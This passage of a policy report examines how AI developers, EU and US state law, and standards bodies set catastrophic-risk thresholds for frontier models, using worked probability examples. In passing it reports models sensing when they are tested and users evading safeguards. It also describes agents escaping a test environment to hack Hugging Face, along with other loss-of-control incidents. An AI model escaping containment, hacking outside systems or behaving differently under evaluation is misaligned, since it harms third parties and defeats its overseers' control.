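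The capability threshold is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If attempts are twice as frequent as the developer assumed, the highest tolerable success rate per attempt falls to 5%, and the permitted addition falls from 5 percentage points to zero. Outsiders can see this assumption and correct it. They can't do that with a threshold worded as "significant help", which also depends on the number of attackers but doesn't state what number it assumes.

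### Baselines, safety margins and totals

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a study led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the companies' methods stage by stage with ISO 31000, Guide 51 and other industries' practice. It concludes that capability thresholds use ability as a stand-in for risk and often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. This makes it harder for companies to justify their safeguards, because the safeguards are no longer tied to a particular accident or attack. Thresholds also work poorly for some harms. For example, testing what hiring software can do won't show whether it treats women unfairly.

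The companies also apply their thresholds differently. Some decide against release when a threshold is crossed, while others add stricter safeguards at each threshold. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets one figure for everyone.

#### Shifting baselines

Many developers measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a rival has already released an unprotected model that raises the risk in the pathogen example from 1% to 5%. A second company with an equally capable, unprotected model could say its model adds almost no risk, because attackers can already use the rival's. Compared with a world without AI, the same model adds 4 percentage points.

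Total risk can also build up over repeated comparisons. If each release may add at most half a percentage point to the existing risk, ten releases that each add 0.4 points will all pass. Starting from 1%, the risk will exceed the 2% tolerance after the third release and reach 5% after the tenth. The French railway principle GAMAB also compares a new system with an existing one, but it avoids this problem because it allows no increase in overall risk.

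Anthropic says it considers competitors because the danger depends on all developers. It argues that if one company paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe, because the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gives this as the reason it no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its models at an acceptable level regardless of what others do.

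The argument has some merit, because in the example no single company can bring the world's risk below 2% while the rival's model remains available. But the rival can use the same argument once the second model is out, and then nobody is responsible for the extra 4 points. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. Its risk reports must state when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and an independent trust must approve it. One of its thresholds also uses a fixed baseline, comparing help with new weapons to what people could do with the best AI models of 2023.

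#### Missing margins

A safety margin allows for errors in an estimate. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should include a margin that covers improvements to a model after testing, tests that don't reveal its full ability, and users who get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave the margin out.

In the pathogen example, safeguards that stop 75% of the added risk just meet the 2% tolerance. If the developer thinks the model might add 8 points instead of 4, it needs safeguards that stop 87.5%. If they stop only 75%, the risk could be 3%. The risk could also be 3% with 4 added points if safeguards that stopped 90% of the added risk in testing stop only 50% after attackers find a way around them.

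Anthropic's first policy had a margin of this kind. The company aimed to test models early enough that they would remain below a dangerous threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective computing power. In 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer. It had admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer, and it said the science was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. The difficulty is real, but greater uncertainty is normally a reason for a larger margin. Testing has since also become harder because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. The August risk report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

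#### No total

Companies usually judge each danger separately. Suppose a model poses a 1.4% yearly risk through each of four independent routes, such as a pathogen, a cyberattack, a chemical weapon and loss of control. Each is below 2%, but the chance that at least one happens is:

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁴ ≈ 5.5% a year

Industrial safety has the same problem of combining risks when a worker is exposed to many hazards that each meet their own target. The problem is harder for AI because the harms differ in kind. There is no agreed way to add the risk of a stolen database to the risk of a poisoned city, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. Anthropic's policy requires each report to assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but it has no rule for combining the individual risks.

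### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, checked what the twelve frameworks commit the companies to. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Researchers scored every company on each criterion from 0% to 100%, and others reviewed the scores for consistency. Vague wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

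| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. Copying would help less with risk tolerance, for which the highest score was 22%.

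Several companies described the harm they wanted to prevent. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI, which makes the Grok models, set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither gave a probability. Without one, an outcome can't be compared with an estimated risk, because almost any powerful technology has some chance of causing it. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented a process for choosing one. None set a substantive numerical target for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them.

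The frameworks can also change after a company sees its results. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 omitted them. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. Scoring also involves judgment, and SaferAI helped write one of the scored frameworks, for the Emirati company G42. The criteria assume that a company should have an explicit risk tolerance, which the developers dispute. A low score on that criterion is good evidence that the tolerance is missing, but it doesn't show that the company accepts a high risk. The study scored Anthropic's 2025 policy, which predates the company's risk reports. The current policy still has no numerical tolerance.

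### Are the estimates too uncertain to bind anyone?

Developers argue that they don't yet know enough to commit to more specific rules. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid and now asks for a strong argument instead. Cohere, a Canadian developer, excluded risks such as self-replicating AI from its framework, partly because it considered research on how likely they are immature.

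In the pathogen example, suppose experts agree on the 5% success rate without AI and on safeguards that stop 90%, but disagree on whether attempts happen once in 20 years or once a year, and on whether the model adds 5 or 40 points to the chance of success. The estimated risk then ranges from about 0.3% to 9% a year. If the tolerable level is 2%, a company could defend a finding that the risk is tolerable, or that it isn't, by choosing its experts. A precise limit might then give a false impression of control, as critics have said of risk calculations for chemical plants.

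Capability thresholds do not remove this uncertainty. A company that releases a model because it finds the safeguards adequate has still decided that the risk is low enough, while being just as unsure about the number of attackers. If it states its range of estimates and the level of risk it tolerates, others can see that it is relying on the lower end of the range.

The history of nuclear regulation supports stating a tolerable-risk figure before risk estimates are reliable. The first full calculation of American reactor accident risk was published in 1975, and an expert review found in 1978 that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still adopted its numerical safety goals in 1986. Its advisers had argued that the goals would make decisions more consistent despite this uncertainty.

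The NRC's goals are a limited precedent. They are not binding rules, so the NRC's experience supports publishing a target more than enforcing one. Engineers can count the failures of a reactor's pumps and valves, but attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals, and deliberate misuse of AI is more like sabotage than equipment failure.

Researchers have started to estimate AI risks where they have the most evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that selects typical attacks, breaks each into steps, estimates how often the steps succeed without AI, and uses test results to judge how much a model helps. Others have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Criminals attack companies with ransomware every day, so a developer could compare its estimate with the number of attacks that succeed after a model's release. The developer would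 have no comparable record to check an estimate for an engineered pandemic.

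## Who sets the catastrophic-risk line for frontier AI today?

Each developer of frontier AI sets its own limit on catastrophic risk. The EU, California and New York require the largest developers to write down how they judge that risk, but none has set a maximum probability of disaster. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model, and California has asked a court to change how OpenAI works, but both interventions come after the company has made its own decision.

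### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. According to a UK government press release, each framework would outline when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". The law firm Freshfields noted that each company makes that judgment itself. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

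Governments had a minor role in setting these thresholds. Companies would take input on them from trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Separately, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any shared thresholds. More companies have joined since the first 16, but the commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for companies that break them.

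### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from the models' advanced capabilities. It doesn't set an acceptable level for these risks, and there is no harmonised standard for these models. Companies can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and which was published in July 2025. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and can expect more requests for information.

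Suppose a developer has a new model that might help people make biological weapons. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), it goes through these steps before release:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
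2. It writes scenarios for each risk, gathers outside evidence and tests the model.
3. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Words such as "moderate" are enough.
4. It compares the estimates with its own acceptance criteria, allowing a safety margin.
5. It proceeds only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards and starts again.

This is the cycle in Guide 51, with more detail about the criteria. For the four compulsory risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The developer also describes the safeguards each tier calls for and estimates when its models will reach the next tier.

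Suppose the developer measures how many percentage points the model adds to volunteers' success rate on harmless stand-in tasks, and sets its tiers at 5, 20 and 50 points. The model adds 12 points, which puts it in the first tier. If the developer assumes that its tests miss a third of the model's real effect, the true figure is 18 points and the model stays in that tier. If it assumes that they miss half, the figure is 24 points and the model needs the stronger safeguards of the second tier. A competitor that had set its second tier at 30 points would not need those safeguards in either case. Both companies would have to justify their tiers and margins, but the Code contains no figures for them.

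It also does not define "acceptable". Its glossary describes acceptance criteria as the criteria a company uses to decide whether the risks are acceptable, which leaves the meaning to the company.

The drafters came closest to choosing a level in the provision on "similarly safe or safer" models. A company has fewer duties, for example towards outside evaluators, if its model performs no better on relevant tests than a "safe reference model" and has no other feature that would materially increase the risk. A model on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Like the French railway principle GAMAB, this provision treats what is already in use as a baseline for safety.

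### What the AI Office can do

The developer submits a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the developer decided to proceed. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and receives an interim version. The Office therefore doesn't approve models in advance the way EASA approves airliners.

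Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce the rules. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents informal dialogue with companies as the first choice. Christoph describes three escalating powers the Office can use if that fails. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself (with access to the source code if necessary), and require a company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

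The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

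Those incidents involved AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and it is unclear whether the Act covers them. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews raised the question of models that escape from a testing environment, and lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, but a model in testing may not be on any market. Signatories of the Code promise to manage risks during development as well.

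The Office could in effect set a limit by rejecting a company's justification. But like a notified body reviewing an infusion pump, it has no numerical limit for judging whether a well-documented risk is too high. It also has few staff. Christoph cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations.

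The European Parliament and the Council set some limits themselves in the AI Act, which bans nine practices as unacceptable, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Inspectors can enforce these bans without estimating the probability of harm because the bans apply to particular uses, but a general-purpose model has no single use to ban.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

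California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025)). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must also publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

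The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths. The California Assembly noted in its analysis of that draft that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain how they managed such risks.

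These figures specify how severe an incident must be but set no limit on its likelihood. Suppose one developer puts the yearly chance of such an incident at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 20. Both must publish a framework, and the law does not forbid either from releasing its model. A developer must also judge whether a very small chance is "material".

Lawmakers did settle one question about marginal risk by exempting information that a model provides if a public source already has it in substantially the same form, as another California Assembly analysis explains. A model that repeats a passage from a library book therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law, even if it makes the passage much easier to find.

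The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A company that makes strict promises therefore has more to breach than one that makes vague ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that the state will find many breaches, arguing in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

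New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). It now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and, like California's law, requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's law, it gives broad rulemaking power to a financial regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). New York could therefore make the duties more specific without passing another law.

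Legislators in California and New York had earlier voted for a qualitative limit. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban, but the amended version does not. Governor Hochul had objected that the bill as drafted imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

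| Text | Status | Who chooses the limit | Harm in figures | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | The company | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | The company, with review by the AI Office | None | None |
| SB 53 | In force | The company | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | None |
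| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | The company | Same as SB 53 | None |

### Compute thresholds

The laws do set one precise technical threshold, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025)). California's threshold is 10²⁶, and New York adopted California's definition after dropping a test based on training costs above $100 million (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is covered in the EU but not in either state. The heaviest duties in both states apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

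Lawmakers base the threshold on training computation because a developer knows that figure before anyone has tested the model, and because more computation usually makes a model more capable. The threshold determines which companies have to assess their risks, but not whether those risks are acceptable, and crossing it doesn't break the law. Two models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations fall under the same rules even if one has well-tested filters and anyone can download the other without safeguards.

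The threshold may also stop covering dangerous models. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a developer could match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations three years later with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

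### Proposals in late 2026

Proposals to move some of the decision to public bodies are at an early stage. After Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November, the European Commission renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, and its president said talks with Congress would take time. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the groups behind the open letter want the EU to support. As Uuk describes them, both proposals concern cooperation and oversight, and neither includes a figure for acceptable risk.

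### Who approves a release

Signatories of the EU Code must divide responsibility for systemic risk among their managers. In the arrangement that the Code treats as sufficient, the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not be responsible for that work, monitors their risk management, and a board committee or independent body oversees the process. The Code doesn't require the monitoring executive to have a veto.

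At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and a board committee provided oversight. The chief executive of each company is therefore responsible for both judging a product's risk and selling it.

Companies can also change the criteria, as Anthropic and xAI have done. OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the EU Code, a company must record how and why it changed its framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. California requires large developers to publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days. These rules let regulators see when a company loosens its limit, but the company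 doesn't need their permission.

People inside the companies disagree about where the limit should be. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The report relied on more than two dozen sources. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training more powerful ones. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and six days later it paused general releases.

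The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common the view is among thousands of employees. It is also hard to tell what they disagree about. Two engineers might agree that a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster but disagree about whether that is acceptable. Or they might agree to accept no more than 0.1% but disagree about whether the safeguards achieve that. Better tests could settle only the second dispute. If a company had published a tolerable-risk level, its staff could at least tell which dispute they were having.

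Models kept internal also get less outside scrutiny, partly because much of the EU's leverage comes from its power over sales. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it gives the state no power to reject an assessment because the risk is too high.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been evaluating the agents' hacking skills. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

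Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and is therefore a public nuisance (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also accuses the company of misleading the public by disclosing only 27 incidents of lost control, when it acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

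The nuisance claim could lead a judge to decide how much risk was too much. In California, an activity is a public nuisance only if it substantially and unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. To apply that test, a court may have to weigh the danger of such experiments against their value, as Lord Justice Asquith weighed risk against cost in the coal mine case. The court would not need SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which the reported damage at Hugging Face falls far short of meeting.

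The claim about misleading the public is easier to decide, because a court can compare OpenAI's statements with its records without judging how much risk is tolerable. If Bonta wins only on that claim, or if the two sides settle, the court may not rule on the level of risk. Even if it did, a trial court's decision would not bind other courts.

The fines would probably not influence OpenAI much. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, although it could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants the judge to order the company to change its practices. Such an order could require particular safeguards in future tests, before another incident occurs. The judge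 would then be deciding which precautions are enough, which SB 53 leaves to the developer.

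## Should AI standards bodies set thresholds or only methods?

Committees that write AI standards could publish methods and leave catastrophic risk to someone else, as other committees have done for chemical plants and medical devices. But no legislature or regulator has yet set a limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. For now, a standard that contained only methods would leave the limit to each developer. Whether a committee should go further depends on which of three decisions it would be taking over:

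- how much risk of catastrophe to accept (the tolerable-risk level);
- how much ability in a model corresponds to that risk (the capability threshold);
- how to find out whether a model has that ability (the test).

In the pathogen example, a regulator tolerated a 2% yearly chance of a successful attack. A model could add at most 10 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, given safeguards that stopped half of the added success. This 10-point limit is a capability threshold, and the developer needs a test of whether its model stays below it.

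Suppose the developer gives 200 volunteers a harmless stand-in task and lets half of them use the model. Of the 100 people without the model, 5 succeed, compared with 11 of the 100 people with it. The measured increase is 6 points, but with so few volunteers the true increase could plausibly be as high as 13.5. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to use such a result. The model passes if the developer compares the measured increase with the threshold, but fails if the developer compares the upper end of the plausible range. With 800 volunteers and the same success rates, the upper end would fall to about 9.7 points, and the model would pass either way.

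The developer therefore has to judge which error would be worse, but this judgement matters less as the number of volunteers grows. Adding volunteers could not show that 2% was the right level of risk to accept.

The three decisions also call for different people. Choosing the 2% takes little technical knowledge beyond an idea of what a successful attack would do, but whoever chooses it needs the authority to decide for everyone who might die. The 10-point figure depends on how many groups would attempt an attack and how skilled they are. Police and intelligence agencies know more about that than software engineers do, and someone has to revise the figure whenever the estimates change. The trial needs people who know how to run experiments, and every company has to run it the same way for the results to be comparable.

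### The case for methods only

Standards committees have the most practice in writing common tests, and these can be very exact when everyone understands the danger. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) gives children's car seats as an example. The American federal standard for them runs to more than 18,000 words and even sets the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes. The institute, a British research organisation, argued that value judgements are harder to separate from technical details in AI because the technology and its harms are so complex.

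In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Roberts and Ziosi examined how well standards bodies cope with this. They interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, work for competing organisations such as industry consortia, or use the standards in government and companies. They included users because people who write standards have an interest in their own organisation writing more of them. The interviewees respected the procedures and reputation of the main international bodies, but described problems with adoption, values, participation and speed.

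Few companies use most of the international AI standards. Industry groups and government institutes publish overlapping guidance more quickly, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of options. A certificate for a language model may also lose its value soon after an auditor issues it, because the developer keeps changing the model. Companies could likewise ignore a committee's capability threshold unless a law gave them a reason to use it.

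Standards committees settle their disagreements on technical grounds, which works better for plugs and pressure valves than for fairness. One interviewee said that standardisation began with purely technical measurements and had little tradition of dealing with social questions. Laws also differ between countries. Another interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to deploy a system that followed a standard based on America's four-fifths rule for hiring tests. A committee can avoid arguing about fairness by turning it into a technical question. For example, one ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness.

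The ISO/IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called it the most diverse standards process they had been involved in. But civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries struggle to find the time to take part. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Some large technology companies place experts on several national committees, which gives them more influence because each country has one vote. OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. A committee setting a threshold for frontier models would therefore lack some of the people who know most about those models.

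An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, and committees typically revise it every five years, though they can start sooner. Anthropic's safety policy went from its first version in 2023 to version 3.4 by July 2026. A committee that set a capability threshold in 2023 might only now be reviewing it. Some interviewees added that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened nearly settled questions. European committees have had similar trouble. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures that October to speed up the standards for the AI Act, and the first harmonised AI standard appeared a year later.

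Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should write process and management standards for "trailing-edge" problems, which are already well established, and leave "leading-edge" technical detail to quicker organisations such as safety institutes and industry consortia. For example, a standards committee could require developers to test a model for dangerous behaviour and refer them to a consortium's benchmark for the test.

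Roberts and Ziosi considered letting the consortia replace traditional standards bodies such as ISO. Something similar happened with the internet, where companies supported the Internet Engineering Task Force instead of ISO. But internet companies needed common rules for their networks to connect, while a chatbot works without a safety standard. Its developer therefore has less reason to cooperate unless a government pushes, and governments already rely on the traditional bodies. Roberts and Ziosi also considered having ISO use its fast-track procedures more often, but thought these would still be too slow for AI and that lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the process.

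Their advice is stricter than "methods only" because it would keep committees from specifying detailed tests of new models as well as thresholds. Committees would specify only the procedure, such as when to test, who checks the result and what to record.

The evidence comes from one case, fairness in language models, and Roberts and Ziosi did not intend it to represent all of advanced AI. Countries disagree about what fair hiring looks like, but none wants an engineered pandemic, so delegates would agree more easily on which catastrophic outcomes to prevent, though they could still disagree about what probability to accept. Unlike fairness tests, tests for catastrophic risk could also spread dangerous information. If a committee specified which steps in making a pathogen a test should cover, it would be circulating part of a recipe to 45 national delegations. Some of these tests would probably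 have to stay with government laboratories or companies that have security clearance.

### Who is on the committee?

Anyone can check a published test by running it, but outsiders can't check a tolerable-risk level that way, so they need to know who chose it and what interests those people had. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry in September 2025, that the committees preparing standards for the AI Act would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about the appropriate level of safety and protection of rights.

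Earlier that year, the European Commission (2025) had told the campaign group behind the complaint that it was "not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with EU Court of Justice case law, which requires the Commission to monitor those bodies in detail. In its reply to her, the Commission accepted that it had this role. Seven of its officials follow the AI committee as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts.

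The Commission still doesn't know who the committee's members work for. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A code of conduct forbids members who use unofficial information from a discussion to reveal who took part or who the participants work for. The Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The campaign group says large technology companies dominate it.

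Counting committee members can't settle that dispute, because some put in far more hours than others. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom big technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. If 40 members of a committee worked 80 hours a week and the other 60 worked five, the 40 would put in over 90% of the hours. These are extremes, but a much smaller difference would still give companies more influence than their share of members suggests.

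When Anjinho closed the case in November, she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she stressed that procedures for writing measures so important to EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies open up their procedures, and made several suggestions.

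Her request doesn't oblige the standards bodies to change anything. In April, Anjinho (2026) had arranged a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal instruments to require more openness from them. The Commission's October proposal for a new standardisation law, which includes published lists of participants, would provide one. Until a law like that is in force, people outside the committee could not find out who had chosen a catastrophic-risk threshold.

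### The case for going further

If a standard sets a method but no tolerable-risk level, an auditor can't fail a developer for accepting too much risk. Two developers could both comply with it, as the two plants did with IEC 61508, and estimate the same 3% yearly chance of a successful attack, yet the one that tolerated 2% would hold its model back and the one that tolerated 5% would release its model. The auditor could still fail a company that had ignored a danger or had no criterion, but a lax criterion would pass if it was well documented.

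The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards contains two requirements that conflict when a standard covers acceptable risk. Reviewers check that a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and that other people can reproduce its tests. A standard that lets each company choose its own criterion does badly on the first point. Reviewers also check that the standard avoids interpreting the law, but a committee that put a number on "acceptable" risk would be interpreting the AI Act, which uses the word without defining it. The committee can't fully satisfy both requirements unless lawmakers or the Commission define the term. The checklist applies to the standards for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but any future standard for frontier models would meet the same conflict if the law behind it were equally vague.

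Waiting for someone else to act is also risky. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report for the International Center for Future Generations, note that several dangerous industries got risk thresholds surprisingly late, often only after an accident that harmed the public. The United States passed a safety law for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. After an engineered pandemic, it might be too late to set thresholds.

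For this reason, Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds now, with doubts resolved in favor of safety. They would set the limit at a "substantial" increase in risk, before the risk becomes severe. For models whose files anyone can download, they suggest a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer can't withdraw such a model after release. They also want some thresholds to apply regardless of a model's safeguards, since users can often get around them.

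The word "substantial" still needs a definition. Raman and colleagues use it to mean more than detectable, but the increase a trial can detect depends on its size. With 100 volunteers in each group and a 5% success rate without AI, an increase must reach about 8 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With 1,000 in each group, about 2 points is enough. A company could therefore raise its own limit by running a smaller trial, unless somebody fixed the trial's size or stated the limit in points.

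Some experts doubt that anyone can set numerical limits for AI yet. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports a discussion that the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute held at the 2025 Paris summit. The participants came from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and research groups. Some argued that aviation's one-in-a-billion target has no equivalent in AI, because frontier models keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

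Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend committees more generally in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They argue that private standards are a "second-best" way to govern AI, and that people shouldn't reject them for falling short of an ideal that no institution meets. Democratic control slows decisions, for example, and the people with the most technical knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards are not binding, that companies may capture the process and that it may lack democratic legitimacy, but they think better design and government support can make these problems manageable.

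Mueller and Yoo also think standards adapt to new technology faster than regulation does, which seems to contradict Roberts and Ziosi. The disagreement is partly about which organisations count, since Mueller and Yoo include industry consortia and internet bodies, while Roberts and Ziosi mean ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency. Mueller and Yoo also compare standards mainly with government regulation, but for catastrophic risk, the alternative today is a company judging its own product. A committee of rival companies, academics and officials would probably be a better judge, but it would be harder to justify if a regulator were willing to set the threshold.

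### If a committee published a figure

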